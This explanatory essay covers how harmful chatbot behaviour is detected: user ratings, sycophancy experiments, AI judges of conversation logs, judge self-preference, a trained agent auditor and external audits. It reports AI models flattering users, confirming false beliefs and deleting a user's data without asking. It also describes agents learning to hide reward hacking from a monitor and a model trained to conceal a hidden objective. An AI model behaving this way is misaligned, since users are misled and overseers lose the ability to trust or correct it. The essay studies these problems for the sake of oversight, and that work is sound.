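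### How users rated these conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the rated interactions, which date from October 2024 to November 2025. In all three categories, the rate was higher for interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In some conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, writing things like "you've opened my eyes". Some confronted supposed conspirators, ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. Users rated these conversations above average too. In other conversations, users had sent a message Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then wrote that they regretted it or should have trusted their own intuition. They rated these conversations well below average.

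The two groups' ratings differ partly because of how the groups were identified. The researchers identified the second group largely by expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" probably won't give a thumbs-up. Similarly, a user who thanks Claude for revealing a conspiracy is likely to rate it well. (Ratings were also low where users seemed to regret adopting Claude's moral judgments, but the researchers had found no confirmed example to test that classifier on.) Still, people in both groups damaged their relationships after following Claude's lead, and ratings fell only in the group that recognized what had gone wrong.

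Ratings therefore reflect harm that users recognise. To recognise it, a user has to notice that something is wrong and connect it with the chatbot's reply. A person who believes that their family is spying on them does neither. The tenant with the lease does both, but only after she has tapped thumbs-up.

Ratings can barely change when users recognize harm late. Suppose 100 people send a message that a chatbot wrote for them, and all of them come to regret it. Twelve had tapped thumbs-up when they first read the draft, and one of the others returns to tap thumbs-down. Twelve of the 13 ratings, or 92%, are then positive, even though all 100 people regret sending the message. People also seldom go back to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out, so Sharma and colleagues expect their own counts of actual harm to be too low.

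### Could something else explain the high ratings?

An above-average rating doesn't show that users liked a conversation because of its harmful features, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who treats Claude as a mentor may approve of nearly everything it writes, and would then have given a balanced answer a thumbs-up too. Sharma and colleagues did check whether the topic explained the difference in ratings, and found a similar pattern across topics.

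Timing may explain part of the high ratings. Approval rose from about 76% in the first month to about 84% in the last, and conversations with harmful potential became more common over the same period. The researchers compared approval of these conversations with the average for the whole period. If such conversations were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, that alone would put their approval about one percentage point above the average.

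The selection method could also have raised the ratings. The instructions for the first screening list unusually strong gratitude as a warning sign, so grateful users were more likely to end up in the group. Random grading errors would lower the group's ratings towards the average by mixing in ordinary conversations.

People who rate conversations are not typical users. They choose to rate, probably more often when a reply is especially good or bad. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users may also complain less about broken answers, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues give this as one possible reason why harmful potential became more common in the rated data, and they don't attribute the increase to any particular model.

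### What a standard reward model preferred

The same paper contains evidence that training need not make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues, with Claude's help, wrote 360 artificial conversations that ended in a request likely to draw out a disempowering reply. In some, the user sought confirmation of a false belief or asked to be told what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each. The researchers then used a reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from random subsets of up to 32, and another model to classify whether the selected reply was disempowering.

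Choosing from more replies means optimising harder for the reward model's score. As the number of candidates grows, the share of disempowering replies among those chosen should rise if the reward model scores them higher than other replies and fall if it scores them lower. The share changed little. For comparison, the researchers simulated one reward model that always chose a disempowering reply when it could and another that always avoided them.

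This result is compatible with the user ratings, because the reward model had not learned from such ratings alone. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The result suggests that a developer can use a reward model without passing on any bias in the raw ratings. But this model did little to correct the problem either, as disempowering replies were about as common among those it preferred as among all the replies Claude produced.

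The test was also fairly mild, because picking the best of 32 replies can only select from what the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually change what it writes, as it did in the experiment with simulated users. The model that judged the replies was also unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that it gave different labels to near-identical replies, and that some labels depended only on whether Claude had added a phrase like "but you know best".

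### Experiments on personal conflicts

To find out whether people prefer replies that mislead them, researchers need to assign the replies at random. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 people in the United States. Their 2025 preprint of the same title reported two experiments, and the version published in *Science* in March 2026 added a third.

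On one Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Researchers tested 11 AI models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They seldom did so bluntly. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes someone who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it reflected a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

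In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

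The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one. Trust was measured from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeling in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to repair the conflict** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
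| **Quality of the reply** | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| **Trust in the adviser's integrity** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| **Wish to return for similar advice** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve matters or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller but in the same direction when people discussed their own lives. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

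The first two experiments also tested possible remedies. A cooler, more machine-like tone did not significantly reduce the effect on people's judgments. Participants trusted a reply less when told that an AI rather than a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. They also considered the sycophantic and critical versions equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, told Stanford that users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. This may be why the flattery doesn't lower their ratings. Many people had complained about the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, but such complaints depend on the flattery being obvious.

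### Was it the agreement or the criticism?

The experiments compare a sycophantic AI with a critical one, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the difference. The sycophantic AI may have made people surer of themselves, or the critical one may have made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

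The comparison is especially hard to interpret for real conflicts. In the imagined ones, forum users had at least given an outside opinion that the person was in the wrong. In the live chats, the AI took its assigned side whatever the person had done. The critical AI may therefore have blamed some participants who had behaved well. Those participants would have been right to rate it lower, and their greater willingness to apologise would not have been an improvement.

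A later study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral AI. The researchers used a second AI model to remove the validating language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This was not a direct or independent replication, because the questions differed from those that Cheng and colleagues asked, and two of the earlier team, including Cheng, worked on both studies. But the result suggests that criticism accounts for some of the original effect.

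The human standard is also open to dispute. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes an exchange of letters in *Science* on this point. The biologist Shaoshuai Meng points out that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people respond to each other in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that no single comparison fits an AI that people use as adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once, and that their results on how often models take the user's side also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers. That makes the reliance on forum comments a less serious problem, but online workers are also strangers to the user, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether people close to the user would judge differently.

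### Do users know their own interests better?

Meng's letter also warns that a less sycophantic AI might lose some of the empathy that people value. A wider objection is that users may understand their own lives better than researchers who read a transcript and call it disempowering.

One of the artificial conversations that Sharma and colleagues published supports the objection. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to eat immediately, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their situation best, and asks what sounds doable. The grader labelled the first reply disempowering. The reward model scored it 0.84 and the other −0.14, which under the usual σ formula would mean that people choose the first about 73% of the time.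 Somebody too tired to think has good reason to choose it, so in a case like this a thumbs-up is probably better evidence than the label.

Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that values are personal, that deferring to someone else need not be harmful, and that users' high ratings of these conversations might reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Anthropic stresses in its own account of the study that Claude was not pushing people towards these conversations. Users asked Claude what to do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer.

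The objection is much weaker for false beliefs. Whether a user's relatives are spying on them is a question of fact, and a false answer serves a user badly if they want to know the truth, however much they like the answer. The objection is also weaker when the conversation harms someone else. If two friends quarrel and only one of them talks to the chatbot, the other may never get an apology and has no way to rate the conversation.

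For decisions about the user's own life, the user's later judgment is a fairer standard than a researcher's opinion, and it is usually better informed than a rating given before the decision has had any consequences. But it can also be wrong. A person may regret a sensible message because it got a rude answer, and someone who still holds a false belief will still be grateful for it.

A long-term experiment could deal with most of these faults. A company could randomly give consenting users either agreeable or balanced advice and contact all of them a few months later, including those who never came back. It could ask what they did and how it turned out, then show them the kind of reply the other group received and ask whether they would still want the kind of advice they got. Researchers could also ask the other person in a conflict and check factual beliefs against records. If people still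 endorsed the agreeable advice, the objection would largely succeed for decisions about their own lives. If their approval dropped, the original ratings would have been misleading. Sharma and colleagues similarly call for randomised trials, user interviews and analysis of many conversations with the same person.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a shorter experiment of this type. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 sessions discussing personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Agreement could be harmful on the topics discussed, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But they also reported less satisfaction with their contact with other people, rating it 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70. They spent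 as much time with others as before, and the researchers found no difference in emotional well-being.

The fall in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it only as an exploratory measure, so it needs replication. If it is real, it is a good example of harm that ratings would miss. Someone who gets slightly less enjoyment from seeing friends has little reason to suspect a chatbot, so they would not rate its advice lower.

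In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a benefit, and an informed user might accept a slight loss elsewhere to get it. But these participants chose after three short exchanges with each version, before any loss could appear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether people would choose differently if warned about this possible loss.

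## Using AI judges to search conversation logs for failures

Ratings miss many harms, but a conversation log also contains the user's request, the reply and whatever the user wrote next. AI judges can read far more of these logs than a company's staff could. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI judges to classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

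### Failures that users never mention

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats without their names. Potts and Sudhof took a random sample of those in English, leaving out sexual content and attempts to get around the safeguards. The judges found failures in 62,557 of them:

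| Kind of failure | What the user did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | Complained, corrected the chatbot or repeated the request | 12% |
| **Invisible** | Gave no overt sign of a problem | 79% |
| **Mixed** | Reacted to some problems but missed others | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing without having got what they asked for. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, as the tenant did. Less common types include conversations that drift off the subject, repeat without making progress, or contain contradictions that the chatbot never acknowledges. Only ten conversations fell into the catch-all type for unexplained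 failures.

First, three models tagged each conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Then Claude Opus 4.6 read a short report of these tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and, if so, what type. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when they worked from the report, compared with 86% when they read the conversations directly.

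This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Two models that read the same summary tend to reach the same conclusion, even if the summary is wrong. In the first stage, where the models had to find the problems themselves, they agreed on 85% of the "factual error" tags and 81% of the "false confidence" tags. Potts and Sudhof measured agreement between models rather than accuracy against human labels, partly because a person can need extensive research to check a single conversation.

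The 79% also depends on how much opportunity users had to react. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they had little chance to complain about the reply. Even in longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible, and a company that looked only for complaints would miss them. Some walkaways may not be failures, though, since people also leave when they have what they need.

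The chatbots in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this is true almost by definition because no user ever saw the new replies. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, though it may overstate the improvement. Potts and Sudhof explain that Opus 4.6 could reliably find the old models' failures because it was much more capable than they were. It had no such advantage over the newer models, one of which was Opus 4.6 itself.

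### How OpenAI searches for conversations that turn sour

A company with hundreds of millions of users needs a way to choose which conversations its AI judges should examine closely. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's approach. AI judges first search past conversations, where users' settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. A reasoning model then examines each one and decides whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quoting the relevant passages. Finally, AI models group the diagnoses into themes so that staff can see which problems recur.

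The judges don't need a list of failures to look for. In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without making clear whether it should delete individual cells or entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking which the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. The judge concluded that ChatGPT should have asked first or chosen a safer method. Sheahan notes that this mistake would have been difficult to detect without the user's report.

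In another conversation, ChatGPT cautioned a user against asking somebody for money, then wrote a polished message asking that person for a gift card. The judge recognised this as a common pattern in romance scams. The search had selected the conversation because the first judge thought the distress described in the messages was the user's own. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". If it was a scam, the victim was not in the conversation, and the user had good reason to be pleased with the message.

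Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. The themes also matched known differences between models, such as GPT-5's tone being cooler than GPT-4o's. This suggests that the judges respond to real differences, but OpenAI already knew about these from social media and its own tests.

Stronger judges did better on a test set labelled by human experts. GPT-5 beat o3, and o3 beat o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. The test set contained a larger share of problems than real traffic does, so a larger share of the judges' alarms would be false in everyday use.

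### What a search by mood leaves out

Some invented numbers show the limit of this approach. Suppose that 10% of conversations turn sour, and that violations occur in 10% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| **User's mood worsens** | 100 | 10 |
| **All others** | 900 | 45 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 55 |

A judge that reads only the soured conversations can find at most 10 of the 55 violations, or about 18%, even if it makes no mistakes. This is still a better use of the judge's time than reading 100 conversations chosen at random, which would contain only five or six violations. When violations are twice as common in soured conversations as in the rest, and a share s of all conversations turns sour, the search can find at most 2s ÷ (1 + s) of the violations. It could find half of them only if at least a third of all conversations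 turned sour.

The search is least likely to find failures that please users. Suppose that 30 of the 55 violations are flattery that users enjoy and 25 are mistakes that irritate them. The ten violations in soured conversations might then be nine irritating mistakes and one case of flattery. Flattery would make up 55% of all violations but only 10% of those that staff see, so they would probably work on the wrong problem first. Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with harmful potential, which suggests that this kind of search would miss many of them.

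The search also misses single-message conversations, because it looks for a change in the user's mood, which can't be seen in a single message. The tenant's conversation is one of these. She had pasted her lease into the chat, so a judge could find the mistake with an external check, but the judge never receives her conversation because the search that selects them relies on an internal check.

A company can measure what its search misses by also giving its judges a random sample of the calm conversations. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about ten violations, so the company could estimate that the search misses about 45 violations in every 1,000 conversations. It could also select conversations on subjects where users are unlikely to notice a wrong answer, such as leases or medicines. Potts and Sudhof similarly suggest worrying about subjects with few visible failures. They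 found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can test the results.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

When a company searches conversations in which users stayed calm, it depends entirely on the AI judge to find failures. The obvious choice of judge is often the model that wrote the replies or a closely related one. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5 was the best judge overall, but it had written some of the replies, and the published averages do not show whether it was more lenient with those.

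One way to find out what a second look is worth is to ask a model to reconsider its answer without giving it any new information. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this with 29 models that anyone can download. Reconsidering lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Elsewhere it helped a great deal. Two of the results show why:

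| | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| **Wrong answers it corrected** | 381 (35%) | 122 (35%) |
| **Right answers it spoiled** | 44 (19%) | 159 (5%) |
| **Change in accuracy** | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their mistakes, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still ended up worse because it had been right 89% of the time, so it had far more right answers to lose. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that were wrong times the fraction of those corrected, minus the share that were right times the fraction of those made wrong. On the reading questions, telling models more forcefully to change their answers hurt accuracy because it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

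Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models, whose errors were more fundamental.

A judge reading a log often has an advantage over Zhang's models because it can see what happened next. Even the model that wrote the macro could have used the new information that the macro had deleted everything. The tenant's log contains no comparable information. A model whose training rewarded bad advice may also defend that advice when asked to review it, as the therapy chatbot trained on simulated users did.

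### Do models favour their own answers?

A judge that ranks its own answers highly may be biased towards them, or it may simply write good answers. To separate these explanations, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

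All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's would have been a misleading measure of this bias, because the count also depends on how good the answers are. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall, and its gap was only 0.97 places. A larger Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 30% of competitors, but that was still 0.73 places higher than the other judges ranked them.

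Hiding the names did not prevent this, and revealing them made the gap slightly smaller. Removing the list of grading criteria had almost no effect. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they prefer. Doctors have not yet finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right about their own answers and the others wrong.

Another explanation is that the judge does not know the right answer. A model that gets a question wrong will often fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own poor answer with an equally poor one from another model. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, only about seven points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across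 repeats of four earlier studies, the judge's difficulty with the question explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some bias remained, and the models were older than those Ansari and colleagues tested.

Telling a judge which work is its own can add to any bias that remains. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no right answers and found no self-preference when judges weren't told whose choices they were scoring. But judges gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to choices labelled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding authorship therefore makes sense, though it won't remove a preference for a familiar style.

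Which judge a company should choose depends on why a model approves its own bad replies. If it does so because they are its own, a different model of the same ability will solve the problem. But if it lacks the knowledge to recognize them as bad, a different model with the same gaps will approve them too.

### When a second model adds independent evidence

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 wrong replies, and each of two AI judges approves 20 of them. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, they will both approve about four of the same replies. If they have the same weaknesses, they will approve the same 20, and the second judge will catch nothing the first one missed. Each judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a company cannot tell from their individual scores how much it gains by using both.

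AI judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models from two vendors and found that they tended to make mistakes in the same places.

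The same problem arises between a judge and the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company or family. The relevant measure is how often a judge catches this particular chatbot's errors, which may be much lower than its accuracy on a general test.

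Although disagreement between models is a useful warning, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect. If the clause in the tenant's lease is badly worded, several models may misread it in the same way.

An AI judge gives more independent evidence when it has information the chatbot lacked, such as the result of running the code or a lawyer's reading of a lease clause. This information can matter more than which company made the judge. Given the lawyer's reading, a copy of the same chatbot would probably catch a mistake about the clause that another company's model, given only the lease, might miss.

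### A separately trained auditor

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for a separate judge. It describes a small model trained to monitor teams of AI agents working on coding, mathematics and web research. After each step, the model either lets the team continue or raises an alarm, naming the step that went wrong and the agent responsible. It is meant to identify the earliest mistake whose correction would have allowed the team to succeed.

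Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent should not check its own work, because the parameters that made a mistake look plausible will do so again on review. They also say that constant self-review can lead an agent to undo correct work, and that a small specialist model can check steps well because checking a step is easier than producing it.

To get training examples, the researchers inserted mistakes into successful runs, so they knew where each mistake was. For runs that had failed naturally, they showed GPT-5.4 the correct final answer and had it propose and verify the step that caused the failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B first on pairs of records that were identical except that one included the faulty step, and then with rewards for naming the right step and agent.

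The score below runs from 0 to 100. It combines the share of failures that an auditor traced to exactly the right step with the share of its alarms that pointed to exactly the right step.

| Auditor | Score | False alarms on sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B, no audit training** | 21.1 | 46.2% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, self-reflection method** | 23.4 | not reported |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no audit training** | 46.6 | 43.2% |
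| **Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training on the same examples** | 61.0 | 37.9% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, AgentForesight training** | 66.4 | 2.4% |

The gap between 23.4 and 66.4 shows that training an auditor helps a great deal. Zhang and colleagues present it as evidence for an external auditor over self-reflection, but no auditor in the table reviewed its own work. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, while the "self-reflection" entry is an untrained Qwen model answering yes or no to whether another model's step contains a critical error. Because nobody trained GPT-5.4-mini to audit itself, the comparison does not show that a separate auditor beats an agent with the same training.

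Most of the improvement in the score comes from ordinary training on the same examples, but the special method produces nearly all of the drop in false alarms. That drop matters because few people would keep an auditor that interrupts four in ten sound runs. The results come from a single training run, though the auditor also outperformed the other tested models on a separate collection of failures from other agent systems.

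The researchers also tested whether the alarms helped agents recover. They restarted 163 failed runs from the step each auditor had identified as the mistake and gave the agents that auditor's diagnosis. With the trained auditor's diagnoses, 107 runs (65.6%) succeeded, compared with 98 (60.1%) with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, a difference that could be due to chance. Apparently, an auditor that is somewhat worse at naming the exact step can still be about as helpful in fixing a failed run.

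The auditor learned from examples labelled using mistakes the researchers had planted or correct answers, not the agents' own judgement. GPT-5.4 may well share weaknesses with GPT-5.4-mini, but it had the correct answer, so it could not mistake a failed run for a success. A company could train a judge for chat logs in the same way where it has such evidence, such as lawyers' reviews of a sample of leases. Advice about a friendship can't be checked against a correct answer, and a judge trained on users' ratings would learn to approve what users already like.

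Even a good auditor can stop being useful if the company rewards the chatbot for passing the auditor's checks. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which agents trained on a monitor's verdicts learned to hide their reward hacking from it, so they don't train their agents on their auditor's verdicts. Sheahan writes that OpenAI uses changes in mood to decide where to look and does not train ChatGPT to improve mood.

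## Audits by people outside the company

When a company searches its own logs, it chooses the judge, the conversations and the findings to publish. An external audit gives at least some of those choices to people independent of the company. How much the auditors find depends heavily on what they are allowed to see.

### What each level of access can reveal

Anyone can audit a chatbot by using it. Researchers call this black-box access because the auditor sees only what goes in and what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access, since it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. An auditor can also easily ask an AI system the same question thousands of times with small changes, which nobody could do with a human recruiter suspected of discrimination. Public use is good for finding failures that anyone can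 produce by asking, such as a wrong answer about a lease or praise for a terrible business plan.

At the next level, auditors use data that users donate, for instance by exporting their chats or by installing a browser extension, as participants did in the audit of Twitter's feed. These data show what the system gave people with real histories of using it. Auditors can also ask donors what happened afterwards, which a company's logs seldom record. But donors are volunteers, and someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy may not want to share those chats with researchers.

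A company's logs cover all of its users, so an auditor with the full logs can draw a random sample, compare groups of users, and look for gaps in the data, such as the training examples that Cursor discarded.

Besides the logs, a company can give auditors access to the model itself and to records of how it was built. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine the model's weights and internal activity, attack it more effectively and retrain it. With "outside-the-box" access, they can read documents, code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. A company can grant one without the other, and white-box access usually leaves out the training data, where auditors can find a bad incentive before the model has learned from it. For instance, Meta's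 training examples already contained the link between goodbyes and hearts.

| Access | Failures it can reveal | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Public use** | Bad answers that anyone can get by asking | Behaviour that depends on a user's history |
| **Data donated by users** | Bad treatment of real people over time | Harm to people who don't volunteer |
| **Company logs** | Rare failures, differences between groups, missing records | Harm that happens after the conversation |
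| **Weights and training data** | Bad incentives, and what the model learned from them | How often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use |

Deeper access isn't always more useful for answering a given question. An auditor can learn how many tenants got bad advice last week from the system's logs, but not from the model's weights.

### A search for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how much access helps auditors by giving a model a secret aim, a form of reward hacking, and asking other researchers to find it. The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model went on to exploit the other five as well, although it had only read about those.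 It had therefore learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models like. The team also trained it not to admit this when asked.

Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing nothing about its aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data, tried to trick the model into revealing its secret, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that often match recognisable concepts. In a follow-up, the researchers also had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model revealed more this way, probably because it had learned to hide the secret only when writing as the assistant.

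Only one team had the shallower access, so its failure could partly reflect skill or luck. The training data also made the task easier than usual, because some of the documents described the biases in plain English. With a log of thumbs ratings, an auditor would have to work out from the numbers that users like flattery. On the other hand, these researchers had trained their model to conceal its aim, while most of the failures in OpenAI's, Meta's and Cursor's products involved no concealment. To find those failures, an auditor mainly needs to see enough relevant conversations.

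### How many conversations an auditor has to read

Suppose a chatbot behaves badly in 2% of its conversations and an auditor reads some at random. Each conversation has a 98% chance of being fine, so the chance that n of them are all fine is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 149. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of meeting the behaviour at least once therefore has to read 149 conversations. In general, for a behaviour that occurs in a share p of conversations, the number is

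n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3 ÷ p when p is small. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad cases, p is in effect half as large, and the number doubles:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Auditor recognises every case | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| **2% of conversations** | 149 | 299 |
| **1 in 1,000 conversations** | 2,995 | 5,990 |

An auditor needs 149 conversations whether the company has a million of them or a billion, so a small outside team can check a very large chatbot if it can get a random sample.

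An auditor may need to see a behaviour more than once, because one strange reply can look like an accident. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of a behaviour that occurs in 2% of conversations, the auditor needs 313 conversations. A sample with no cases does not rule the behaviour out. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 22% chance that 149 conversations will contain none.

The calculation assumes that each conversation is an independent draw, which is often untrue of donated data. Suppose the chatbot mistreats 2% of users in all of their conversations and everyone else in none. An auditor who collects ten conversations from each of 15 volunteers has 150 conversations, which seems like enough. But the sample contains only 15 people, and the chance that it includes a mistreated user is about 26%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor needs 149 different people.

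Logs can also greatly reduce the number of conversations an auditor needs to check. If the auditor guesses well about who is at risk and uses the logs to select a group in which one conversation in five goes wrong, a random sample of 14 is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If the guess is wrong, though, the auditor may choose a group that the problem doesn't affect and miss it.

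This arithmetic doesn't apply to test messages that the auditor makes up, because they aren't a random sample of real conversations. If they lack whatever triggers the behaviour, it won't appear in the test. In the experiment with simulated users, the trigger was in the notes about the user, so an auditor using a new account could get sensible advice every time, no matter how many messages they sent. Auditors can invent users with long histories and plausible problems, but they have to guess which details will trigger the behaviour.

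### When users do the auditing

Users meet a product in more situations than any auditor could invent. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, the title of a paper by Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), is also their term for what users do when they notice a fault and investigate it. Their best-known case is the tool Twitter used to crop pictures for previews. In 2020 a white user posted a picture of himself with a Black colleague, and the preview cropped out the colleague. Other people then ran their own tests. Some swapped the colours of two politicians' ties to see whether a red tie affected the crop, and found that it did not. A Twitter engineer joined in to say that the tool did not use face recognition. Twitter had tested the tool for bias before launch, but people used it in ways the company had not expected. Twitter promised to change how previews worked.

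Professional testers may not know which failures to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months removing gender and racial biases from software that captions pictures. After launch, the team learned from users that the software was calling mosques and synagogues "churches".

User audits don't always produce good evidence, and the amount of attention they get is a poor guide to whether they are right. Business owners suspected that Yelp, a review site, hid positive reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They shared their experiences on the site's forum for years, and people filed almost 700 lawsuits, but nobody proved the bias and the suits failed. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category discovered that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, yet the discovery got little publicity,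 perhaps partly because the guests could communicate only through hotel reviews. The site later lowered the minimum score to 1.

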